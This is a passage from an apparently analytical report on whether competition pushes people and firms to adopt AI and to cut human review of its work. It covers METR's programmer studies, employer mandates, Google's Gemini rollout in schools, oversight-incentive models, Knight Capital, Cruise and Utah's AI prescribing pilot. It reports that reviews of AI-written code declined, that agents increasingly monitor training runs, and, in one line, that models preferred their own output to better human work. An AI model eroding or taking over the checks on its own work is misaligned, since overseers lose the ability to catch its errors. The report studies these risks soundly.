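| Second experiment, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but either could be due to chance. METR (2026) called them unreliable, mainly because so many programmers were avoiding work without AI. More programmers than before declined to take part. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, though METR thinks only a minority of tasks were missing. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so the true saving is likely to be larger than the table suggests.

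METR also lowered the pay it offered, from $150 an hour in the first experiment to $50 in the second. It believes that programmers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason for their reluctance and that the lower pay probably contributed. Expectations and pay changed at the same time, so the data can't separate their effects. METR could isolate the effect of pay by randomly assigning programmers different rates. The extra pay someone needs to work without AI would directly measure how much they lose by refusing to use it.

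The experiment is much stronger evidence about what programmers are willing to do than about what they are able to do. One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours alone, which suggests they still expected to be able to finish them unaided. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which also suggests reluctance more than inability. METR didn't test whether anyone's unaided programming had got worse, although programmers in other research report less practice at writing code.

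Their expectations may also have been wrong. Participants in the first experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down.

Competition can't explain much of the programmers' reluctance to work without AI, because they chose their own tasks and the software they worked on is mostly free. But a firm that banned AI might have to pay programmers more, or hire from the shrinking group who don't mind. It is also becoming harder to measure how much is lost by refusing AI, because the comparison requires people who will work without it.

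### Orders from employers

Some employers require their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a baseline expectation and would count in performance reviews. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. Two months later Julia Liuson, a senior executive at Microsoft, told managers that using AI was "no longer optional". In August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given engineers a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm that ordered its developers to double their output with AI.

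Coinbase did not permit its engineers to refuse to use AI, so for them it was not optional. Whether Coinbase itself could have refused is a separate question. Managers who mandate AI probably believe it gives them a competitive edge, but the mandate is poor evidence that it does. Lütke's memo at Shopify warned that stagnation was "slow-motion failure". That may be true of online shopping, but he could have believed it even if Shopify had lost no customers.

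Meta's experience suggests that managers have more freedom than their staff to decide how much AI to use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Meta announced in 2025 that it would grade employees on their "AI-driven impact" from 2026. By June 2026, with its AI bills soaring, the company was moving to cap how much AI they used. Meta could decide that some of the use it had encouraged wasn't worth the money.

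In October 2026 the magazine WIRED reported interviews with more than two dozen anonymous workers, mostly about HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette, three of the five largest American book publishers. According to Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026), the workers described publishers using AI to write publicity copy and emails to literary agents, often on executives' orders and without telling the public or asking authors.

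HarperCollins bought licences for Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and according to one employee its leaders then realised they didn't know how to use it. Managers made dozens of staff "AI Champions" and asked them to find uses for it in monthly meetings. When some of them raised legal, ethical and environmental worries, the person leading the meeting called these "the cost of doing business". HarperCollins didn't reply to WIRED.

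HarperCollins bought an AI tool before it had found a use for it. That looks more like fear of missing out than a response to a rival's measured advantage, because a publisher that had watched a rival get ahead with AI would presumably know what the rival was using it for. At Simon & Schuster, workers learned of a trial of Skan AI, software that tracks how people work and looks for tasks to automate. WIRED reported that KKR, the investment firm that bought the publisher in 2023, seemed to have urged the trial. KKR may have had competitors in mind, but an owner who wants higher profits would do the same without any competitors.

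Workers at these companies resisted with some success. One employee said that Simon & Schuster had eased off after complaints at staff meetings. When staff began signing a letter against Skan AI, the chief executive replied that the company had not decided to use it. The company also says that none of its AI tools is mandatory. As with the crewless subway train in 1961, managers probably gave in more easily because they were conceding little. Bestselling authors later complained in a WIRED feature that publishers' AI tools had led to invented quotes, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*.

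Staff can also feel forced to use AI when no one has ordered them to. Some of those WIRED interviewed were using it reluctantly because layoffs had left teams of five or six people handling two or three times as many books. Their position is much like that of the radiologist whose quota was set on the assumption that a machine would help. A survey by the Book Industry Study Group found that nearly half of the industry's professionals used AI for work and that 98% had significant concerns about it, Publishers Weekly reported. Such wide use clearly doesn't show approval, although people can worry about a tool and still choose it freely.

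### Google and the schools

Schools rarely lose pupils to others with better search tools, so competition has little effect on whether they let pupils use AI. For many schools, the pressure in 2026 came from Google. On 10 August, it began switching on its AI chatbot, Gemini, for students of every age in Google Classroom, the service teachers use to set and collect work. Google had previously switched it on automatically only for students aged 18 and over. More than 150 million students and teachers use Classroom, according to SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026).

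On 3 November Google appeared to retreat, turning Gemini off for school pupils until administrators turned it on. Google Search would also be off by default, and according to the first reports, a school that rejected AI would have to give up Search as well. The president of New York's teachers' union accused the company of holding school districts hostage. Google then clarified that administrators could turn on Search and leave Gemini off.

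*Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026) explains that the retreat was only partial. Search still includes AI Overviews, which summarise the results at the top of the page, and AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation. Google offered schools no version of Search without them, and it told the news site Ars Technica that the clarification wasn't a change of policy. Mir (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, described the choice as "accept generative AI or de-google your school" in *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS*.

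Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* reports that the AI features in Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments the organisation tried on them, and that no parent, pupil or administrator could turn them off. A pupil who only meant to look something up may find the answer already written.

A large school district can take steps against AI in Google Search. Los Angeles, the second-largest district in the United States, restricted pupils' use of AI in September and has reportedly used another company's app to block AI Overviews, according to *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026). *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that districts were also considering dropping Google's products altogether unless the company gave them a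 permanent way to avoid the AI. That would be expensive, because classrooms across the country use Google's Chromebook computers and teaching tools. A small district may have neither the technical staff to maintain a blocker nor enough pupils for Google to worry about losing them.

Google announced the new controls without a start date. AFP's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026) reports that they would begin in the United States and then spread worldwide. It is therefore still unclear how much choice schools will end up with. The protests did win them the right to keep Search without Gemini, but Google had changed the default for millions of children twice in one term, and no school board voted on either change. A school can be free to refuse AI and still lose the product it relied on to do so.

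Competition with other AI companies may have encouraged Google to make the August change. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had begun giving American schoolteachers free access to its premium service. AI companies have an interest in reaching pupils before their competitors do. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a critic who thought Google was trying to "force people to use AI" for business reasons. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's offer influenced Google's decision.

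### Can the public avoid AI?

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 70% of the British adults surveyed thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to, and 42% said they deliberately limited their use of it. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults in June 2026 for researchers at King's College London and the research programme Responsible AI UK.

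These two answers are compatible because people can be exposed to AI without delegating anything to it. They are exposed when a bank uses AI to screen their loan application or an advertiser shows them generated pictures, and they can't prevent either by not using ChatGPT. The 70% figure is therefore evidence that people feel unable to escape other people's use of AI, not that 70% would struggle to stop using it themselves. The survey also measured what people believed, not what happened to those who tried.

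Among the 42% who limit their use, 29% chose privacy and security as a reason, more than chose any other. Another 22% preferred to keep working as they did. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI*, the survey report, that rejecting AI isn't simply a matter of lacking skills. Gen Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.

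Some people use AI and wish they didn't have to. One respondent quoted by Roar News explained that people could no longer get away without it, then wrote, "I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing." A single comment can't show how common this view is, but a survey by Britain's official statistics office, ONS (2026), suggests that enthusiasm is limited. In June 2026, 25% of adults thought AI could make their job easier, while 41% didn't think it could have any positive effect on their lives. If so many people see no benefit for themselves, preference alone is unlikely to lead everyone to use AI.

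### How large is the edge?

Programmers adopted AI early and in large numbers, so if it gives a large competitive edge anywhere, it should be in software. In 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

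The gap between 180% more code and 30% more releases could arise even if the extra code was useful, because producing software also involves deciding what to build and testing it. Suppose coding made up 36% of the work on a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before. Each release would then take 77% of the time it used to, which allows 30% more releases. A firm that looks only at how much code its rivals write will greatly overestimate how far behind it is.

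A 30% rise in releases could still hurt a firm that refuses to use AI, depending on why downloads lagged. Suppose total downloads stayed the same and were split equally among releases. If other firms made 30% more releases, each release would get about 23% fewer downloads. The firms using AI would end up where they started, while a firm still releasing at the old rate would lose 23% of its downloads, much like the farmers in Cochrane's treadmill who didn't adopt new technology. If the extra releases were instead minor updates or apps that nobody wanted, the firm would lose almost nothing. A market-wide figure is consistent with either case, but only the first would put real pressure on firms to use AI.

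Outside programming, handing over whole tasks still seems to bring little advantage in at least some skilled work. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which reports how six recent models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

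A research group that refused to delegate such tasks entirely to AI would therefore lose little quality, and its work would probably improve. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and work that is worse than an employee's can still compete if it is cheap enough. The first power looms, for example, were slower than a good hand weaver. Epoch also graded the models' own work, so its test doesn't measure how much better an employee does with AI than without it, which is the comparison that matters to most firms.

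### Do firms that refuse lose out?

There is little direct evidence that firms lose customers, staff or funding by refusing AI. Firms that use AI do better than others, but they also tend to be larger, so AI may not be the reason. A fair test would compare similar firms, only some of which can use AI.

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies whose work was more and less exposed to generative AI. During the ban, the shares of the more exposed companies returned about 9% less. This suggests that investors expected the loss of AI to matter, even that early in the technology's spread. But the study measured investors' expectations over only a few weeks, so it doesn't show that any company lost a customer, and these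 companies hadn't chosen to go without AI.

The evidence on whether staff want to use AI is mixed. METR's programmers disliked working without it, while workers at the publishers objected to working with it. An employer could lose people by adopting AI or by refusing it, depending on whom it employs.

In the book trade, competition puts some pressure on authors, mostly those who self-publish. The romance novelist Coral Hart told The Guardian that Amazon's Kindle store favours "those who can produce a new book at least once a month" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions*, 2026). Few people can write that fast alone. Hart also knew of authors who hired more than a dozen ghostwriters, so the pressure to publish quickly doesn't depend on AI, but AI has probably made the market much more crowded. More than 4 million new books came out in the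 US in 2025, a third more than the year before, and The Week's *When bots write books* attributes most of the rise to self-publishing. A novelist who takes two years to write a book has to compete with all of these for readers, but nobody seems to have measured how many readers such novelists have lost.

Companies that gain from AI also predict that refusing it will be costly. According to *Move over for AI* in the Dublin Review of Books, Cambridge University Press told its authors that letting AI systems use their work would be "crucial" to selling their books in the long term. The publisher was asking them to sign a licence allowing this use at the time, and it offered no sales figures to support its forecast. An author could also sign the licence and still write every word without AI.

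### Selling the absence of AI

Companies may even win customers by leaving AI out or making it optional. Singh (2026), in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, points to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that lets people turn its AI features off, and the note-taking app Obsidian, which leaves AI to optional add-ons. Google's search engine suggested DuckDuckGo to a user who wanted to avoid AI. In a poll on the article's page, 64% of voters wanted fewer AI features and 2% wanted more, but only 104 people voted, and they had chosen to read an article about avoiding AI. DuckDuckGo is also free, so its users haven't shown that they would pay extra for a product without AI.

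Publishers have more at stake. Jane Friedman, a journalist who covers the industry, told Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) that publishers and agents were trying to work out how much AI assistance would mean "we could lose more money than we stand to make". Publishers have cancelled books whose authors they suspected of using AI. Michigan Public (2025) reported that more than 70 writers asked publishers in June 2025 to promise never to release books created by machines, and that more than 1,100 people signed the accompanying petition within a day.

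Hachette told WIRED that it supports AI for operational purposes but not for creative ones. A publisher thinking about its customers would probably draw the line in roughly the same place. Readers care who wrote a novel and can punish a publisher that deceives them. But they never see the marketing plan or the email to an agent, so their dislike of AI does little to protect the people who used to write those.

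## Does competition also push people to stop checking AI?

A firm that competition forces to use AI may still control what the AI does, because using AI doesn't require the firm to stop checking its work. For example, a publisher can let AI draft its publicity copy and still have an editor read every line before it goes out. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for staying in control of very capable AI relies on this distinction. But checking takes time, and a firm that skips it can undercut competitors that don't.

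### What checking costs

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. AI can do it in 5, but a person then needs 25 minutes to review the work properly. The job now takes 30 minutes, so the firm works twice as fast as before. Faster AI would hardly help, because even if AI did its part instantly, the review would limit the speed-up to 2.4 times. A rival that skips the review works 12 times as fast as it did without AI, and finishes six jobs in the time the careful firm takes to finish one.

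Dropping the review is sometimes sensible. Suppose the reviewer's 25 minutes cost the firm $25, the AI makes a serious mistake in one job out of 100, and review catches every mistake. The firm then spends $2,500 for each mistake it catches, which is a waste if a mistake costs $500 to fix. But the firm will compare the $2,500 only with its own losses. If each mistake costs the firm $1,000 and its customers $9,000, and the customers can't make the firm pay, the firm saves money by dropping review, even though each $2,500 spent on review would prevent $10,000 in losses.

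A firm can also review only the jobs where the AI is likely to fail. If that is one job in five, the average job takes 10 minutes and work goes six times as fast. Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations at the Wharton School, thinks knowing when to step in will be a very valuable skill. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* gives the example of a radiologist who knows which conditions AI reads well and concentrates on the others. To do this, she has to stay good at reading scans herself, but people lose practice at work they delegate.

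Human review can even make the results worse. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. In such work, a firm can become faster and more accurate by removing the human reviewer.

### Paying people to pay attention

In 2025 Cachon and Hamsa Bastani described a "human-AI contracting paradox". The more reliable AI becomes, the more a firm has to pay people to check it properly.

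Suppose a firm pays a reviewer a bonus whenever a job turns out to be correct, but can't see whether the reviewer checked it. A proper check takes effort that the reviewer values at $25. If the AI is wrong once in 100 jobs, a reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus 99 times out of 100. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by one percentage point, so it's worth the effort only if the bonus is at least $2,500. The firm has to pay that bonus on every correct job, although nearly all of them would have been correct anyway.

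In general, if the AI's error rate is *p* and a check costs the reviewer *c*, the bonus must be at least *c*/*p*. Checking saves the firm *p* times the cost of an error, so the firm gains by paying the bonus only if an error costs it more than *c*/*p*².

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed for each correct job | Paying it is worthwhile if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $250 | $2,500 |
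| 1 in 100 | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $25,000 | $25 million |

If the firm could see who was really checking, it could pay $25 a check. At an error rate of 1 in 100, checking would be worthwhile whenever an error cost more than $2,500. When an error costs between $2,500 and $250,000, a check is worth more than the effort it takes, but a firm that has to rely on bonuses won't pay for it.

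According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in this position may limit or delay its use of AI, rely on AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had earlier found something similar to the last option. In their model, a firm that wants its staff to make an effort invests less in making its AI reliable. Competition makes it harder to delay AI or buy a less reliable system, because the firm gives up part of its competitive edge. A firm that accepts occasional failures keeps its full edge until a failure happens.

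The paradox depends on strong assumptions. The reviewer cares only about money and effort, the firm can't observe the effort, and pay depends only on whether the work is correct and can't fall below zero. If the firm could fine a reviewer $2,500 for each missed error, it would hardly need a bonus. Few workers would accept such fines, but a doctor can lose her licence and a pilot can die in a crash, so both have strong reasons to check. The result therefore applies better to someone paid a few cents to label a picture than to a surgeon.

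Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, it has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, as in the table. More complicated schemes, such as a large prize for a perfect batch, can't avoid the problem either, but the proven minimum pay for them grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, this minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so it triples when errors fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, instead of growing 100-fold. Real schemes may cost far more than the minimum.

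Their solution is to plant errors. If the firm puts a mistake into one job in 20 and pays the reviewer $500 for each one caught, checking is worth $25 a job to the reviewer however reliable the AI is. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. The planted mistakes have to look like real ones, and someone has to remove those the reviewer misses. Even with planted errors, the reviewer still needs 25 minutes, so the firm still works only twice as fast as it did without AI.

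### Will the market punish carelessness?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They concede that when a system needs constant human approval, the approval becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses to a less safe rival. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also describes an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, which makes the AI's work harder to follow.

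They reply that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", and that firms can control it through auditing and monitoring, without constant approval. In the 60-minute example, a firm that fully reviews one job in 20 averages 6.25 minutes per job and still works 9.6 times as fast as before. Auditing a sample shows how often the AI makes mistakes but misses most of them, so it suits work where people can correct mistakes later.

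When carelessness harms other people, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulators, who can take a long time to act. Boilers on American steamboats began exploding in the 1810s, and the explosions had killed more than 2,000 people by the time Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852.

### Self-driving cars

The essay's main evidence that safety is good for business comes from four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious, had the best safety record and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively and did worse on safety, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive, but when the essay came out in 2025 it was too early to say how much that would hurt the company.

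Cruise's decline began on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, partly because officials said the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Although the accident happened on a public street in front of witnesses, the company still had some control over what the regulator saw.

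Narayanan and Kapoor think that the companies' safety practices helped cause their success or failure. That is plausible, but the sample is only four companies, and Waymo also had an early start and Google's money. Much of the punishment also came from the state. The essay describes regulation's role as small but helpful, yet it also says that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence.

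Waymo tested its cars for years with people at the wheel and then took the people out, so it didn't win by having a person check everything. Uber's case shows how little a human in the car may add. In 2018 one of its test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while the employee assigned to watch the road was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one a few months earlier. The car drove itself well enough most of the time for her to stop watching, as Bastani and Cachon would predict.

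### Automated trading

In automated trading, a person can't approve each decision because the programs trade in fractions of a second. The programs in the two best-known failures were much simpler than today's AI, but firms competing on speed had delegated to them completely.

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. When the market opened, old code on that server began sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Before trading began, its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight needed a rescue within days and merged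 with a competitor the following year.

Knight's losses could hardly have been more severe or come more quickly, and almost all of them fell on the firm itself. Yet the risk of such losses hadn't led Knight to take basic care. The threat of losses doesn't ensure that firms are careful, especially when failures are rare. If weak checks give a firm a 5% chance of ruin each year, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten years. During that time, its lower costs could drive more careful rivals out of business. Alchian argued that firms survive by doing better than their rivals. A firm can do so for a decade by taking a risk that hasn't yet gone wrong.

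In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, other traders suffered much of the damage. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on American shares. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of price. Other automated traders began rapidly passing the contracts back and forth, which raised trading volume and sped up the program's selling. At the worst point, the Dow Jones share index was down about 9% on the day. The futures exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Regulators later required similar pauses for individual shares.

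These circuit breakers are good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor. They kept some control over trading without needing a person to approve anything, and because they bound every trader, nobody lost business by accepting them. But they are unusually easy to install on exchanges. Everyone trades through the same few systems, a sudden fall in price is an obvious warning, and exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards. No similar mechanism exists for the thousands of employers who each use AI to screen job applicants.

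### Who notices the error, and who pays?

The market gives firms a reason to check AI when its errors are easy to see, appear quickly and hurt the firm that deployed it. If any of these conditions is missing, dropping the checks can be profitable for a long time.

| Error | Is it easy to see? | How soon? | Who bears most of the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits someone | Usually | At once | The victim, then the company if courts or regulators act |
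| Knight's runaway orders | Yes | Minutes | Knight |
| The flash crash | Yes, but the cause was not | Minutes | Other traders |
| A social media feed harms its users | Researchers disagree | Years | Users |
| AI wrongly rejects a job applicant | Rarely | Perhaps never | The applicant |
| AI writes code that is hard to maintain | Rarely | Months or years | The firm, but often a different team |

An employer that uses AI to reject applicants never learns how well they would have done the job. The employer could repeat the same mistake thousands of times without noticing a financial loss. A rival that pays people to reread every application has higher costs and may see no benefit.

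Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the market check failed for social media. TikTok's success pressured its competitors to let algorithms choose more of what people see, and regulators were slow to act. It is hard to trace a teenager's unhappiness to a particular feed, whereas a crash usually has an identifiable cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. That is reasonable, but it means their claim about business sense holds only for some uses. For the rest, their argument depends on regulators being able to detect harms that firms may not notice.

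### Evidence from 2026

The most detailed evidence about what happens to checking comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many code changes as before the order, and AI had written about 90% of all changes. The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

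| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These shares and the growth in output suggest that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

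The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so the company may have been right to review less. He and colleagues caution that reversals and quick fixes are short-term measures, which miss some defects and are weak evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may also miss the same mistakes as the AI authors. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the possibility that AI systems' errors are more correlated than people's, in which case a second system would catch fewer mistakes than a second person. The study covers one unusually enthusiastic company and doesn't show that competitors forced the change, but it does show that human review can decline when managers set a target for output and none for review.

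When one person saves time with AI, someone else often has to check the result. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, most respondents said that AI had given them more changes to review and that careless AI-written submissions from newcomers added to the pressure.

The companies that build AI compete intensely and use it heavily, so they should feel any pressure to drop human checks early. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* says Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said much of its recent progress came from AI helping to build its successors, but that people would keep oversight of the process. The 88% figure measures how often people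 were involved but not how carefully they checked.

OpenAI's agents are working without help more often. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimate that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is a kind of checking, so AI may take over some oversight before it takes over the harder engineering. OpenAI still describes people as central to its work, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The estimates measure how often agents needed help, so someone may still have checked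 the finished work.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, evidently doesn't expect the market to provide enough caution by itself. In September 2026, he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Data from Anthropic suggest that users change how they supervise AI as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users of the company's coding agent let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This looks like a move from approving each step to monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The data can't show how many mistakes users missed, and an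 experienced user may interrupt simply to change the instructions.

Utah is testing a planned reduction in checking. In October 2026 it allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to new patients. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample. The service starts at $4.99 a month. If a doctor's time costs $2 a minute, two and a half minutes of review would use up the monthly fee, so the price probably depends on the doctor reviewing less.

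The trial is well designed in some ways. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should be minor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. The company therefore pays for more of its own errors. But 500 patients are too few to reveal a rare problem. Even if none of them suffered a serious error, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 170.

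Nolla faces less pressure to weaken its checks than the software company's reviewers did. The agreement lasts 12 months and covers only the service that Nolla proposed. A competitor would also need the state's permission to prescribe in the same way, so it couldn't just skip the doctor and charge less.

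## Can a state refuse when its rivals do not?

Utah can decide whether any company may let AI prescribe drugs there, so a cautious company needn't fear that a reckless one will undercut it. No government has that power over other countries' armies, so if one army gains an advantage by letting AI choose targets, its rivals can't turn to a regulator to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their case for control through deployment. Their main remedy for careless competition is regulation, which is missing between rival armies.

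Losing is also worse for a state than for a firm. When a firm closes, its owners lose money and its staff have to find other jobs, while a state that loses a war may lose its territory or independence and never get another chance. States also hide what their weapons can do, which makes it hard for other states to check whether they are keeping a promise.

In an example with made-up numbers, two states would both prefer that neither delegated a certain military task to AI. A state that delegates loses 5 if its rival holds back and 10 if the rival delegates too, because the systems are expensive and could cause accidents. A state that refuses loses nothing if its rival also refuses, but it loses *L* if the rival delegates. If *p* is the chance that the rival delegates, the expected loss is *pL* from refusing and 5 + 5*p* from delegating. Refusing is the better choice only if *p* is below 5/(*L*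 − 5).

| Loss from refusing alone (*L*) | Refusing is better only if the chance that the rival delegates is below |
|---|---|
| 20 (a setback) | 33% |
| 100 (a lost war) | About 5% |

Neither state in this example wants to take advantage of the other. But when refusing alone could lose a war, each would delegate if it thought there was a 6% chance that the other was cheating. They would then be stuck in what Schelling described as the worse of two stable outcomes, which they could escape if they trusted each other.

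Inspections can create that trust for some weapons. During the Cold War, each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos. But the only difference between a drone that waits for a person's order to attack and one that doesn't may be its software, which its owner could change after the inspectors left. Inspectors who read the software might also learn how to defeat the drone, so few armies would let them read it.

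### Japan's guns

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. According to Kirkus Reviews, Japanese gunsmiths soon improved them, for instance with a cover that let a gun fire in the rain. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. His account became a popular example of a society giving up a military technology.

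Japanese historians reject much of this account. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that a 1588 order to disarm villagers was mainly about who could carry swords. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for killing animals that ate their crops. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. The shogunate, Japan's military government, also required at least one lord to keep 80 guns ready in case of war.

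People mostly stopped shooting at each other. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would use guns against the other, and villagers who took guns to an uprising fired them as signals. Enomoto attributes this restraint to the country's unification, harsh punishments for private violence, and villages that decided who could be trusted with a gun.

Japan therefore regulated guns without giving them up. But it fought no major wars between 1638 and the 1850s, so it had little reason to develop better ones, and its soldiers still carried matchlocks long after European armies had replaced theirs. Also, unlike a state, a domain lord who neglected his guns didn't have to worry that a neighbour would invade with better ones, because the shogunate ruled over the lords and would have stopped the war.

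In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Edo Bay with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned with a larger fleet the next year, and the shogunate signed a treaty. Two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought foreign warships in the 1860s and fared badly. Both domains bought modern weapons and helped to overthrow the shogunate in 1868. The shogunate had other troubles, including debt, but it could no longer hide its military weakness.

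Perrin also thought the story proved that a society can prosper without economic growth, but the historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, could not see how it did. A narrower, safer lesson is that Japan could let its military technology stand still while no strong rival threatened it, as Dafoe's theory would suggest, and could no longer do so once one arrived.

### Missile defence

Navies automated some of their defences because people are too slow to stop a missile. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water when it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile will hit the ship in about 90 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, or about 30 seconds if it travels at 900. In that time, the crew has to notice the missile, decide that it is hostile, and fire early enough to destroy it at a safe distance, perhaps while several others approach.

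The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since about 1980, can detect, track and fire at a missile without orders once the crew sets it to automatic. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, but few captains would want to rely on manual control after the attack.

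Automatic defences also kill people by mistake. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crews could overrule it, but they had only seconds to decide whether to do so.

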